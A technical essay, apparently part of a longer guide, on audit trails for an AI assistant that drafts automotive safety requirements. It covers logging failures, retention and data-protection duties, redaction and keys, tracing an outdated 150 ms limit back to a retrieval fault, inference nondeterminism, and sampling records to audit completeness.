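When the log database is down or its disk is full, the software must either stop the assistant or let engineers keep using it without a complete record. NIST's catalogue leaves this choice to the organisation. Its control AU-5, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires an alert to named people within a set time and an action the organisation has defined beforehand, such as shutting down the system, overwriting the oldest records or ceasing to write records. Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures* describes a stricter option, which requires a full or partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation unless another way of logging exists.

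*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) documents a system that can continue when logging fails. Its agent plans and supervises chemistry experiments, and a separate optimisation service chooses the next conditions to try. The service records each tool call only after completing the operation. By default, this logging is "best-effort", so if the write fails, the operation stands and an internal counter goes up by one. Someone monitoring the counter can then notice persistent gaps.

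That is a defensible choice for a laboratory. One of the agent's campaigns ran for five days on a flow reactor, and stopping it because of a logging fault could have wasted time and material. But the counter shows only how many records are missing, not which ones. The service also has an optional strict mode, which returns an error to the caller when logging fails but can't undo the operation, because the service has already committed it. To prevent unrecorded actions, the software has to write the record before committing the operation.

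Shaw tested a system that decides whether an AI agent's tool calls may run and stores each decision before it answers. If it can't store the decision, it returns an error. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected its components in 13 ways and sent about 156,000 requests. When the database was set to confirm writes only once they were on disk, no decision that reached a client was missing from the log.

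In 287 cases, the system logged a decision but the client received no answer, so a log entry doesn't prove that the action took place. The response to an error is configurable. By default, the system lets the call run and writes a gap marker, a separate record that the call ran without a decision.

If every decision must be stored first, speed is limited because a chain accepts only one new record at a time. On Shaw's laptop, one chain handled about 58 decisions a second before delays became too long. Processing and exchanges with the database, rather than waiting for the disk, took up most of the time for each record. An engineering department needs less than that rate. If 1,500 engineers each trigger 30 inferences a day, the assistant performs 45,000 a day, or about 1.6 a second over eight hours. Even with three records per inference and peaks of ten times the average, the rate stays below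 50 records a second.

The supplier can therefore stop the assistant for safety work when logging fails, and an engineer can write a requirement by hand in the meantime. The software should store the complete input before it calls the model and the output before it shows the draft. If the second write fails, the engineer doesn't see the draft. For questions about the cafeteria menu or the wording of an e-mail, the assistant can continue without a full record and leave a gap marker with the time, the user and a request number. The software should write these markers to a different disk, or the same fault will stop them too.

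Simultaneous writes to an audit ledger can also lose records without any error. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 9.66% of records were lost with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Hash chains are especially vulnerable because two programs that read the same last digest will both try to add the next record. The usual remedy is to let only one program write at a time, as Shaw's system does by locking the end of the chain.

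### How much to keep, and for how long

The figures above give 1,500 × 30 × 220 working days = 9.9 million inferences a year. At 80 kB each, they take up 792 GB. That allowance is generous for the inferences behind REQ-217, the longest of which had 4,586 input tokens, or roughly 18 kB of English text. Twenty years of records come to about 16 TB, which fits on one large hard drive, so keeping three copies in different buildings takes three drives.

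Hash chains and Merkle trees add little storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per event for the structured record with its digests, which would come to about 5 GB a year. An inclusion proof for the whole year would need 24 digests (768 bytes) instead of 20.

Keeping the records usable for that long is harder. Material that supported the approval of the example vehicle has to remain available until 2046, nearly twenty years after the assistant drafted REQ-217. By then, the company will have replaced the logging software several times. Converting old records to a new format changes their bytes, so the digests no longer match. The company therefore has to keep the original bytes with the converted copy, along with a description of the fields and of the exact format of the hash function's input. Restoring and verifying a sample every few years would reveal problems while someone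 still remembers how to fix them.

If the company loses an encryption key, it loses the records encrypted with it, however many copies it has. A signature from 2027 may not prove anything in 2046, because certificates expire and an algorithm that is safe today may not be safe by then. The company should archive the public keys and certificates with the records. Before an algorithm becomes unsafe, it should also obtain a new timestamp that uses a stronger algorithm and covers the old records and signatures. The company usually can't preserve a hosted model, because the vendor will have retired it long before 2046.

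Storage costs are no reason to delete anything, but confidentiality is. The supplier can set retention by consequence, for example like this:

| Consequence of the inference | Full content | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It fed a safety work product, like the three inferences behind REQ-217 | As long as the vehicle's safety documentation, here until 2046 | Nothing, unless a dispute is open |
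| It fed another work product, or a reviewer rejected the draft | Until two years after release | Time, model version, document revisions and digests |
| No work product is on record | Until the next baseline, and at least 12 months | Time, model version, document revisions and digests |

Even after the content has gone, the list of document revisions lets an engineer find every inference that used revision C.

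Nobody knows what an inference will affect when the model runs, so every record should start with the longest plausible retention period. The software can shorten that period once the baseline exists. The main risk is pasted text, because it has lost its trace identifier. Before deleting the third group of records, the software should therefore compare their answers with the new baseline and keep any that closely match it.

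The table has two exceptions. The supplier must stop deleting records when it learns of an accident or claim, and conversations about possible safety defects may fall under the longer US retention rule. If one inference in ten belongs to the first group, the supplier keeps about 80 GB of full content a year for the long term and has 90% fewer old conversations to protect.

### Duties to keep less

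The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies because the trail contains personal data. Even a staff number such as E-087 is personal data, because the supplier can look up whose it is. Article 5 allows only data that is necessary for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it is needed. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased, with exceptions including legal obligations and the defence of legal claims.

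A supplier usually can't cite vehicle law as the legal obligation for keeping an ordinary assistant's logs, because none of the laws discussed earlier requires them unless the company has used them as evidence. It therefore needs its own justification, such as defending itself against liability claims. That justification is convincing for the review of a braking requirement but weak for a question about parental leave, which an engineer may well type into the same chat window. The supplier can avoid part of the problem by telling engineers what it records and giving them a different tool for private questions.

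In Germany, the supplier also needs the agreement of its works council, which represents employees within the company, before it switches on an audit trail that identifies reviewers. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act requires this agreement for technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long interpreted this to mean devices capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, and an audit trail that identifies reviewers is clearly capable of it. If the supplier and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

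The agreement will probably limit searches by name and forbid rankings of reviewers. This needn't weaken the safety argument. The test described earlier, in which the supplier plants outdated limits in 60 drafts, measures how often reviewers as a group miss an error, and the supplier can report this rate without naming anyone. Because the test secretly checks people's work, the supplier should agree on it with the council beforehand.

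The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information as a trade secret only if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The trail contains copies of the carmaker's interface specification, so letting every developer search it could undermine the carmaker's claim to secrecy and breach the supplier's contract. Each stored passage needs at least the access restrictions of its source. A confidentiality agreement may also require the supplier to destroy the carmaker's documents when the project ends, including the copies in the trail. The supplier should negotiate an exception for safety records at the start, because the carmaker will need those records too.

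If the supplier stores only references to licensed standards, as suggested earlier, an assessor needs access to the cited edition to see what the model received.

With a hosted model, the vendor also receives every prompt, and its contract determines how long it keeps them and who may read them, for example to look for misuse. When the supplier deletes a record, the vendor's copy may remain, so the trail should include the retention terms that applied on that date. Asking the vendor to keep nothing protects the carmaker's specifications better, but it leaves no independent copy to check the trail against. In one set of runs by Dai and colleagues, the model provider's stored copy of every call matched their separate log byte for byte. The supplier could compromise by having the vendor keep only request numbers, times and token counts.

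### Redaction, keys and access logs

Deleting text from a record would normally break the hash chain. To avoid this, a company can store the content separately and put only its digest in the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises AI agents' actions, clears the encrypted content of records older than the retention period, but keeps the rows and adds an entry for the redaction. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that the company deleted the content on purpose.

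This may not satisfy the right to erasure. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) uses the same separation and notes that compliance with Article 17 requires a legal analysis. The digest can also reveal a staff number, because with only 1,500 engineers, anyone can hash every number and see which digest matches. The software should therefore add a long random value to the content before hashing it, and delete that value with the content.

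The auditor loses any facts that the supplier redacts. If the supplier had redacted the third inference of TR-88213, the auditor could still establish when the model ran and that it produced some output, but not that the draft contained 150 ms. The auditor could check a copy of the draft kept by the carmaker against the digest only if the random value still existed. Hashing each field separately helps, because the supplier can then remove a reviewer's name and leave the draft and its sources readable.

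Encrypting records with separate keys allows more selective access. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a key for each batch of records from a master key, and a key for each record from the batch key. An auditor who investigates three records receives three keys and can't calculate the others from them. But if a court orders the company to hand over a batch key, every record in that batch becomes readable.

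Derived keys also make deletion harder. Destroying one record's key doesn't erase the record, because the company can derive the key again from the batch key, and the batch key from the master key. Destroying all three makes other records unreadable too, including the review of REQ-217, unless the company has stored their keys separately. For a trail with different retention periods, an independent random key for each record is simpler. At 32 bytes each, 9.9 million keys take up about 317 MB a year. Independent keys also make erasure possible on write-once storage, because the company can destroy a record's key and all its backups while the encrypted text stays on the disk.

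When records are encrypted, the auditor depends on whoever holds the keys. That person can delay an investigation or release only the harmless records, and it is hard to tell whether a missing key was lost or deliberately destroyed. The company should log every key it destroys, with the reason, and have two people from different departments approve the destruction.

An access log records who has read the trail. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also logging exports of evidence, and ordinary searches should be logged too. The works council can then check whether managers have searched for particular reviewers, and the carmaker can see who has opened its specifications. The log also shows the supplier what an assessor is looking for. If an assessor searches for latency limits, for example, somebody may prepare an explanation within hours. One way to avoid this is to export the agreed records in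 full at the start, so that the assessor can search a separate copy.

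## Reconstructing an answer and finding its errors

Suppose that in June 2027 a test engineer at the supplier notices that REQ-217 allows 150 ms, while the interface specification in force allows 120 ms. The supplier now has to find out where the error arose, because a model error, a failed search and reviewers' inability to recognise an outdated source each need a different repair.

### Six questions in order

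Investigators diagnose an error by following the information from the document collection to the reviewer. This order saves work because they check whether a passage reached the model before they examine why the model didn't use it.

| Question | Where to look | Finding for REQ-217 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the right document in the index? | Manifest of IDX-1184 | Yes. The manifest lists revisions C and D, both as "released" |
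| Did the search retrieve it? | Rejected candidates, list CL-88213 | Yes. Revision D ranked second of 32, with a score of 0.82 |
| Did it reach the model? | Reranker's scores; stored input | No. The reranker placed revision D sixth and kept five passages |
| Did the output follow its input? | Third inference and passage 2 | Yes. The draft repeats the 150 ms from revision C |
| Did a tool return wrong data? | Both database queries; database revision 90412 | No. Neither result contained a latency limit |
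| Did the reviewer see the source? | Review RV-5102; version of the review form | Only partly. The form showed the passage's title and text but not its revision |

The third question is the first one answered "no". Revision D's passage includes a new paragraph about diagnostic messages, so it matched the request slightly less well overall than revision C's, and the reranker placed it one position too low. The underlying fault is that the supplier had set no filter on validity status, so an outdated passage could be ranked alongside the current one. Adjusting the reranker would be the wrong repair, because a reranker rates relevance and both passages are relevant.

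The manifest's status for revision C is an outdated copy, so a filter that relied on it would have let revision C through, and the supplier might have thought the problem was solved.

The remaining questions are worth answering even after the engineer has found a fault. The fourth shows that the model did not cause the error. If the draft had said 100 ms, which appears in none of the passages, the engineer would have suspected the model first. To answer the fifth, the engineer can repeat both queries against a copy of the database at revision 90412 and confirm that "no matches" was accurate. The sixth reveals a second fault. The missing filter led to a wrong draft, and the incomplete review form then made it easy for that draft to enter the baseline.

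### When the search returns the wrong passage

An automotive study shows how much can go wrong at the second question. AUTOSAR is a common architecture for a vehicle's basic software, the drivers and services beneath the applications. Engineers who analyse its safety need to know which modules depend on which, because faults can spread along these dependencies. Hammad, Moro and Taher (2026) describe an assistant that drafts such analyses from 128 AUTOSAR specifications in *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation System for Automated Functional Safety Analysis*. They tested whether the assistant could find the 95 documented dependencies of 15 modules, and compared it with two simpler setups.

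| Setup | Found | Invented | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without documents | 33 | 89 | 62 | 0.304 |
| Similarity search, best five passages | 41 | 0 | 54 | 0.603 |
| Exact filter on the module's name, plus a check for documented references | 95 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

With similarity search, the model invented no dependencies but missed more than half of the real ones. The search often returned passages about a module with a similar name, such as the CAN interface instead of the CAN driver, even though the right specifications were in the index. An engineer who read only the answer would have seen a short list of correct dependencies, with no sign that any were missing.

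The improvement in the third setup must come mainly from the filter, since a check that only rejects dependencies can't find new ones. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Hammad and colleagues chose the 15 modules themselves and took many of the reference answers from the same sections of the specifications that their software extracts. Two dependencies also came from hand-written rules. Three safety engineers informally reviewed some drafts and found them useful, but noticed that the system missed implicit dependencies such as shared memory.

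Filtering by name would not have helped with REQ-217, because revisions C and D have the same name. A closer parallel is an experiment by González and Díaz (2026) in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. They indexed five correct documents alongside five altered copies, which contained errors such as a speed of light of 250,000 km/s. They asked 25 questions and had a model rate from 0 to 1 how well the retrieved text supported each answer without contradicting it.

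Adding the altered copies to the five correct documents raised the average similarity of the retrieved passages slightly, from 0.871 to 0.884, but lowered the average support score from 0.984 to 0.878. In four cases that González and Díaz describe, the answer was correct although another retrieved passage contradicted it. Someone who graded only the answers would have missed these conflicts. The experiment was small, with one run per question, and the same model wrote and rated the answers.

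Comparing REQ-217 with its five passages would reveal no such conflict, because none of them came from revision D. González and Díaz also propose a check that extracts facts from every document in the collection and lists those whose values differ between sources. On the supplier's index, this check could have reported 150 ms and 120 ms, and named both revisions, before anyone asked for a requirement. It would also report every legitimate change between revisions. An easier first step is to search the manifest for documents with more than one revision marked as released.

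### What the answer cites and what supports it

The third and fourth questions need separate measurements, because a model may receive many passages and use only a few. Two analyses of requirements traceability show how much this matters by comparing five designs, including ordinary similarity search and GraphRAG, which starts from similar passages and then follows the links between requirements. Each design answered 296 questions three times, using a collection of 1,132 requirements in the style of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software.

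The first analysis, in *Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences* (Akarsu and Özdemir, 2026), treated every requirement that reached the model as cited. The second, in *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues, 2026), counted only the identifiers that appeared in the answer. The table gives the F1 scores with one of the two embedding models they used.

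| Distance between requirements | What counts as cited | Similarity search | GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link | Everything retrieved | 0.454 | 0.224 |
| One link | Identifiers in the answer | 0.757 | 0.751 |
| Two links | Everything retrieved | 0.548 | 0.308 |
| Two links | Identifiers in the answer | 0.712 | 0.720 |

GraphRAG was the worst of the five designs at both distances by the first measure but tied for best by the second. It gave the model about 15 requirements per question, of which only 12% to 13% were relevant, but the model cited about five of them and chose far better than chance. A supplier that evaluated only the retrieved passages might therefore reject a design whose answers were as good as any other's. No design scored above 0.26 by either measure on questions that spanned three or more links, and the path from a vehicle-level requirement to a software test can easily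 be that long.

The absolute scores deserve some caution because the papers describe the collection differently. The first says a model anonymised real, confidential requirements, while the second says a model generated synthetic ones. The reversal doesn't depend on which description is true, because it comes from scoring the same kind of output in two ways.

Akarsu and colleagues found that 48% to 65% of the items GraphRAG cited were in the reference set, depending on the collection and the embedding model. This suggests that between a third and a half of the citations were wrong, but the measure is indirect. They compared the cited identifiers with a list of expected ones and did not compare each sentence with the passage it cited. Whether an item is on the list does not establish whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

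Akarsu and colleagues also used two models to judge whether the retrieved text supported GraphRAG's answers. The share judged to be supported fell from 74% for questions about one link to 40% for questions about three or more with GPT-5.4, and from 78% to 33% with GPT-4.1. The trend is the same for both models, but their individual verdicts are unreliable. When the researchers gave them the same stored inputs eleven weeks later, GPT-5.4 repeated its verdict in 56% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in about half, no more than chance would produce.

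A supplier therefore shouldn't rely on a model alone to check citations. The conventional program described earlier checks numbers and document revisions with the same result each time, and an engineer can judge the rest.

### Four levels of reconstruction

"Reconstructing" an inference can mean anything from reading its log to rerunning the whole assistant. Each level requires more material than the one before and is used to answer a different question.

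| Level | What it needs | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the record | Complete records whose integrity someone can verify | What the software retrieved, sent and received, and who accepted the result |
| 2. Check the output against the stored passages | Full text of the output and the passages | Whether the passages support the output |
| 3. Re-run the model on the frozen input | The exact input and settings, and the same model version | What this model tends to produce from this input |
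| 4. Re-run the whole pipeline | All of the above, plus the index snapshot, search models, tools and database state | Whether the assistant as a whole arrives at a similar result |

The first two levels are enough for most of the diagnosis of REQ-217. They need no model, so an engineer can work through them years later. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, separates its replay modes similarly and specifies what each one guarantees. Three of its five modes only read the record. A fourth reruns the agent's program with the stored model and tool responses, which shows whether the surrounding software still handles them the same way.

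One of NovaFabric's modes compares outputs by textual similarity, which, as noted earlier, can hide a wrong number. For financial work, *LLM Output Drift* (2025) counts two outputs as factually different if their cited sources differ or if any number differs after the software has standardised the format. This test would suit requirements too. The paper also allows a 5% tolerance for some financial queries, which would be a mistake for a safety limit because it would accept 126 ms in place of 120 ms.

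The third level also allows the causal test mentioned earlier, in which an engineer changes the number in passage 2. An unlikely number such as 137 works best. If 20 runs all give 137 ms, the limit comes from that passage. NovaFabric has an experimental mode for such changes, but currently only a changed model response affects the program being re-run. A changed tool result appears in the new record but doesn't affect the run, so a user could wrongly conclude that the tool had no effect on the answer.

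At the fourth level, it matters whether the tools are live. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay in a frozen environment. If a live rerun gives a different answer, the cause may be the model or data that has changed since the original run. A stored list of tool results isn't always enough for a controlled replay, because the model may make a call that isn't in the list. If it searches for "braking delay" instead of "brake command latency", the list has no matching entry, but a copy of the requirements database at revision 90412 could still be searched.

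Full re-runs quickly diverge from the original. *Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA* (2026) explains that one different intermediate result changes the model's next input and can alter every later decision. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports that in re-runs with a hosted model, 52 of 56 calls no longer followed the original path, which left only four pairs of calls to compare. If a full re-run of the REQ-217 request produced a different draft, the supplier would have to compare the two traces step by step to find where they first diverged.

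### Why the same input can give different outputs

A model often gives different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token. One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and so does the next sum. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

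The order changes because a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the batch size depends on how busy the server is, and that common software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The calculation is repeatable for any given batch, but a user can't control who else is using the server. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the result can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text can then diverge.

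In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different outputs. All of them had the same first 102 tokens. When the lab used batch-invariant software, which keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

The model's preferred token rarely changes at any single step, but an output has many steps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and only where the top two tokens had been nearly tied. The third inference for REQ-217 produced 506 tokens, including its reasoning. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, about 62% of repeated runs (1 − 0.9981^506) would differ somewhere. In the paper's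 separate test with mathematics problems, 53.8% of whole outputs differed.

Most of these differences would probably change the wording of REQ-217 but not the number. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation matters most for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and is negligible near 0 or 1. When a model copies a limit from a passage, the digits are likely to have a probability near 1, while the choice between "deliver" and "send" is likely to be less certain.

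Hosted models show the same instability. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, asked a hosted model to rank ten candidate solutions, then resent 100 identical requests the next day. The ranking changed in 22 cases, although all recorded metadata stayed the same. In later tests, repeats on the same day agreed about as often as repeats on different days, so most of the variation seems to come from normal operation. Median agreement at four providers ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so changing vendors didn't help. The task was unusually sensitive, because many candidates were nearly tied and a single changed token could alter the ranking.

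Silent changes to the model are a separate cause of differing answers. The judges in the study by Akarsu and colleagues had fixed, dated version names. GPT-5.4 repeated 88% of its verdicts on the same day but only 56% after eleven weeks, a drop too large for ordinary variation to explain. The vendor may have changed the model or the software around it, and a customer can't tell which. An audit trail still needs to record the dated version, but this doesn't guarantee that a model with the same name will behave the same way later.

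Rounding is also why a seed doesn't guarantee an identical answer. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed fixes only the random choices in sampling. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports that none of four repeated calls to a hosted model gave the same output, even with identical inputs and seeds. That test used temperature 1.0, and the provider may have ignored the seed. On a server the researchers controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched exactly.

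A supplier that needs exact replay should therefore run the model itself. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. This mode is slower, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty put the slowdown from batch-invariant software at about a factor of two. They found no changed tokens when they used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, but this roughly doubles the memory and computation.

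Even then, the supplier has to test replay under realistic conditions. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server with batch-invariant software, and disagreement rose 8.4-fold when other requests arrived at the same time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model was perfectly repeatable at every batch size they tried with inputs of 512 tokens, but not with inputs of 384, so testing only the longer inputs would have missed the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also change the output, especially for models that reason at length. An archived model may therefore give different answers when it is run on different hardware in 2046.

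### What to tell an assessor who asks for repeatability

An assessor may ask the supplier to generate REQ-217 again and show that the result is the same. *LLM Output Drift* says financial regulators demand proof that repeated runs produce identical outputs. None of the automotive standards described earlier clearly requires such proof for an engineering assistant. AUMOVIO's guidance rejects unstable text as evidence, but its objection is to text that nobody saved.

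An assessor can check a stored output without regenerating it. The work product is the saved sentence, and whether it is correct depends on the specification in force. The assessor can verify the sentence's digest, compare its number with passage 2 and look up the status of revision C. Two assessors who do this will get the same result, whatever has happened to the model. *Pollard* (2026), which describes a system for controlling AI agents, makes the same distinction. Others can recalculate all its published totals from the stored records, but running the hosted models again would be a new experiment.

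Regenerating an answer also provides only weak evidence of its quality. If the model wrote "150 ms" in all 100 runs, the requirement would still be wrong. Nor would different wording in a later run make the reviewed sentence less accurate.

A general claim about the assistant, such as "it copies limits correctly", is a claim about its failure rate, so the supplier has to support it with many runs of the current version. If a step is exactly repeatable, such as a search on an unchanged index, the supplier can also show this by repeating the step.

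Once a vendor withdraws a hosted model, the first two levels of reconstruction are still fully possible, but the third is not. The supplier can still repeat the search at the fourth level if it kept the index and the search and reranking models.

A substitute model can help narrow down the cause of an error. Akarsu and colleagues gave the stored search results from 332 runs to a different model, and the ranking of the designs stayed the same. The supplier could send the stored input for REQ-217 to three current models. If all three draft a limit of 150 ms, the error probably lies in the input. The test can't show how often the old model would have made other mistakes, such as choosing the wrong revision when given both.

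### Replaying decisions without calling a model

If the software made a decision by fixed rules, an engineer can change a rule and apply it to the stored data without running the model again. Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues (2026) tried this in *RagHarnessDebugger* with an assistant that answers questions about non-disclosure agreements. The assistant drafts an answer, looks for more evidence and proposes alternatives. An acceptance rule then helps decide whether an alternative may replace the first answer. The assistant records every step in a hash-linked trace, and a separate program audits the frozen traces without calling a model or having access to the correct answers.

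In 800 runs on 100 contracts, the repair steps in the first version of the assistant corrected about 33 wrong answers but spoiled about 34 right ones. The ordinary accuracy score hid this because it barely changed, from 80.25% for the initial answers to 80.12% for the final ones.

Dechtiar and colleagues then revised the assistant. The new version spoiled far fewer answers but still missed 77% of possible repairs, cases where the first answer was wrong and a valid alternative was right. On 22 other contracts, it missed 76%. The audit program flagged runs in which the acceptance rule had blocked an alternative. On the first set of contracts, it flagged 15% of the runs, which contained 45 of the 51 missed repairs. On the second set, it flagged 13%, which contained 38 of the 44. Most flagged runs had correct answers, so reviewers can use the flag to decide which runs to check first, but they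 still have to judge each answer.

The stored data also made it possible to test one part of the rule, a veto on any alternative that an independent reading had objected to. Replaying the 800 runs without the veto took no new model calls and showed that it had prevented 40 wrong changes and blocked 25 right ones, so it was worth keeping. Such a replay is valid only if the trace contains everything the alternative decision depends on. Any change that would have given the model a different input needs a new call.

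The revised version reached 81.38% accuracy, a small gain over the first version that was within the margin of error. Contract questions with three possible answers are also much simpler than drafting requirements. The method is still relevant to vehicle development because filters, rankings and acceptance rules work in much the same way there.

### Correcting REQ-217 and testing the correction

The supplier first corrects the requirement to 120 ms through its change process and uses the forward query on revision C to find other affected work. It then fixes both process faults. During retrieval, the software now checks the document management system for the specification revision that applies to the project and excludes the others. The review form now shows each source's revision next to the applicable one.

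The filter must not always select the newest revision, since an older vehicle may still use revision C. It also needs an exception for passages like the fifth, which came from an archived project. Such passages are useful as examples of wording if the form labels them clearly.

The supplier can run a first test using only the stored record. Removing revision C moves every passage below it up one place, so revision D rises from sixth to fifth, the last place that reaches the model. The other passages' scores don't change, because the reranker scores each passage separately. However, if the filter removes revision C before the search, a new passage enters the 32 candidates, and the record doesn't contain its score. The supplier can obtain the missing score by repeating the search on index snapshot IDX-1184.

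The second test checks what the model writes from the corrected input, so it needs new model calls. If 299 runs all give a limit of 120 ms, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence that the model gets the limit wrong in fewer than 1% of runs, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. The claim holds only for this input and the current model version. At about 5,100 tokens per run, the test uses roughly 1.5 million tokens.

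The supplier should also test cases in which a simpler correction would fail, and repeat these tests after every change to the index, the prompt template or the model.

| Test case | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The original request, for the current project | Revision D reaches the model and revision C doesn't |
| The same request, for an older vehicle that still uses revision C | Revision C reaches the model |
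| The index marks both revisions as released | The first two results stay the same |
| The document management system is unavailable | The assistant drafts no limit and gives the reason |
| The old draft with 150 ms appears in the new review form | The reviewer rejects it because the form shows revision C next to revision D |

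## Auditing the trail itself

The supplier could diagnose REQ-217 because the trail contained every record it needed. An auditor has to check whether the trail is also complete for requirements that nobody has investigated. An internal auditor, who works for the supplier but outside the project, and an external assessor can use the same tests. A valid hash chain doesn't prove that the trail is complete, so the auditor starts by looking for missing records.

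### Counting from outside the trail

Checking that the trail is complete requires a token count that the assistant's own software didn't produce. For a hosted model, the best source is usually the vendor's usage report. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, for example, reports tokens by model, workspace and access key for each day, hour or minute. The auditor adds up the tokens in the trail and compares the totals with those in the report.

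Suppose the vendor counted 199.2 million input tokens on a day for which the trail contains 196.5 million. At about 4,430 tokens per inference, roughly 610 of the day's 45,000 inferences are missing, or 1.4%. Per-minute figures help find the cause. If the whole gap falls within seven minutes, the logger probably failed. If the gap is spread over the day and limited to one access key, some application is probably calling the model without logging.

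Some differences between the trail and the vendor's token counts are harmless. The vendor refused one request for REQ-217 because of a rate limit, so the trail contains four attempts, but the vendor would normally count tokens for only three. Anthropic also lists cached and uncached input separately, so an auditor who leaves out the cached input will find a false discrepancy.

The vendor's report can have gaps too. According to Anthropic, requests from the test page in its developer console carry no access key. For companies on its Enterprise plan, the usage figures leave out ordinary text chats and the coding assistant Claude Code, and these figures cannot be reconciled with the cost figures. An engineer could draft a braking requirement in a text chat without changing the total that the auditor checks. A gateway's count also misses every call that bypasses the gateway.

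Token totals would still match if a logger saved the counts but lost the passages, so the auditor also has to start from the work products. The auditor checks that every requirement marked as AI-assisted in baseline BL-31 has a trace and that the trace contains the draft.

Unmarked requirements are harder to find. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a laboratory study in which 28 developers couldn't reliably recognise short pieces of machine-generated code, so reading through the baseline is unlikely to help. Searching the stored outputs for similar text can find drafts pasted from the assistant, but not those from an outside chatbot.

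### What 71% completeness would mean

Tao and Ishikawa (2026), in *Externalizing Requirement-to-Repair Artifacts as Observable Traces for LLM-Based Program Repair*, measured how often such a chain of records was complete. Their system, THEMIS, turns a bug report into a code change and records each stage. They counted the cases in its logs for 300 bugs in Python projects where selected fields weren't empty.

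| Group of fields | Cases with all fields filled |
|---|---|
| History of conflicts between requirements and code | 300 (100%) |
| Reasons for the change | 288 (96.0%) |
| Requirement, target in the code and expected behaviour | 222 (74.0%) |
| All three groups | 214 (71.3%) |

Of the 86 incomplete cases, 82 lacked one group and only 4 lacked two. Since a gap at any link makes the whole chain incomplete, a chain with many links can be incomplete quite often even if each link is fairly reliable.

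A filled field can still be useless. Of the 222 cases in the third row, 138 had only a generic summary of the problem, such as a note that the software had found no clear relationship. THEMIS fixed 22.0% of the bugs with complete records but only 12.8% of the others. Tao and Ishikawa suggest that difficult bugs may have disrupted both the repair and the record. If an engineering assistant behaved the same way, its records would be missing most often for difficult problems, where an assessor most needs them.

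THEMIS is a research system, and its fields differ from those of an engineering assistant, so its 71.3% rate of complete chains does not predict the rate for such an assistant. But that rate would be unacceptable in a safety project. If BL-31 contained 400 AI-drafted requirements, about 115 would have a broken chain, and reviewing those again from the original documents, at half an hour each, would take more than 57 hours. Broken chains would also affect searches. Three accepted requirements had revision C in their input. If each independently had a 71.3% chance of a complete chain, a search that depends on the chain would find all three only 36% of the time. For safety work, the supplier should aim for a complete chain every time and explain each exception.

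### How many records to sample

Software can check every record for empty fields and wrong digests, but a person has to judge whether a passage supports a requirement or whether the reviewer's reasons make sense. Nobody can do that for 9.9 million inferences a year, so the auditor takes a random sample.

The calculation is the same as for the planted errors. If a share p of the records is faulty, n random records are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n, and limiting this to 5% gives

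n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Records to check without finding a fault |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% are faulty | 59 |
| Fewer than 1% are faulty | 299 |
| Fewer than 0.1% are faulty | 2,995 |

For small fault rates p, the required sample size n is about 3/p. The claim holds only if the auditor finds no faults. To tolerate one fault and still claim a rate below 5%, the auditor has to plan for 93 records from the start, because enlarging the sample only after finding a fault weakens the claim. The auditor must also define a fault beforehand. Otherwise, the auditor may be tempted to excuse a missing passage in one record when the other 58 have no faults.

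The formula assumes that the records are independent. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, reports that a model wrote 140 briefs without a natural error. That would put the error rate below 2.1%, but the paper calls the count of 140 generous because the briefs came from only 20 packets of material. Similarly, the three inferences for REQ-217 share the same passages and template. It is better to sample requirements than inferences, and to draw them from the requirements database, because a sample from the trail can't include anything the trail is missing.

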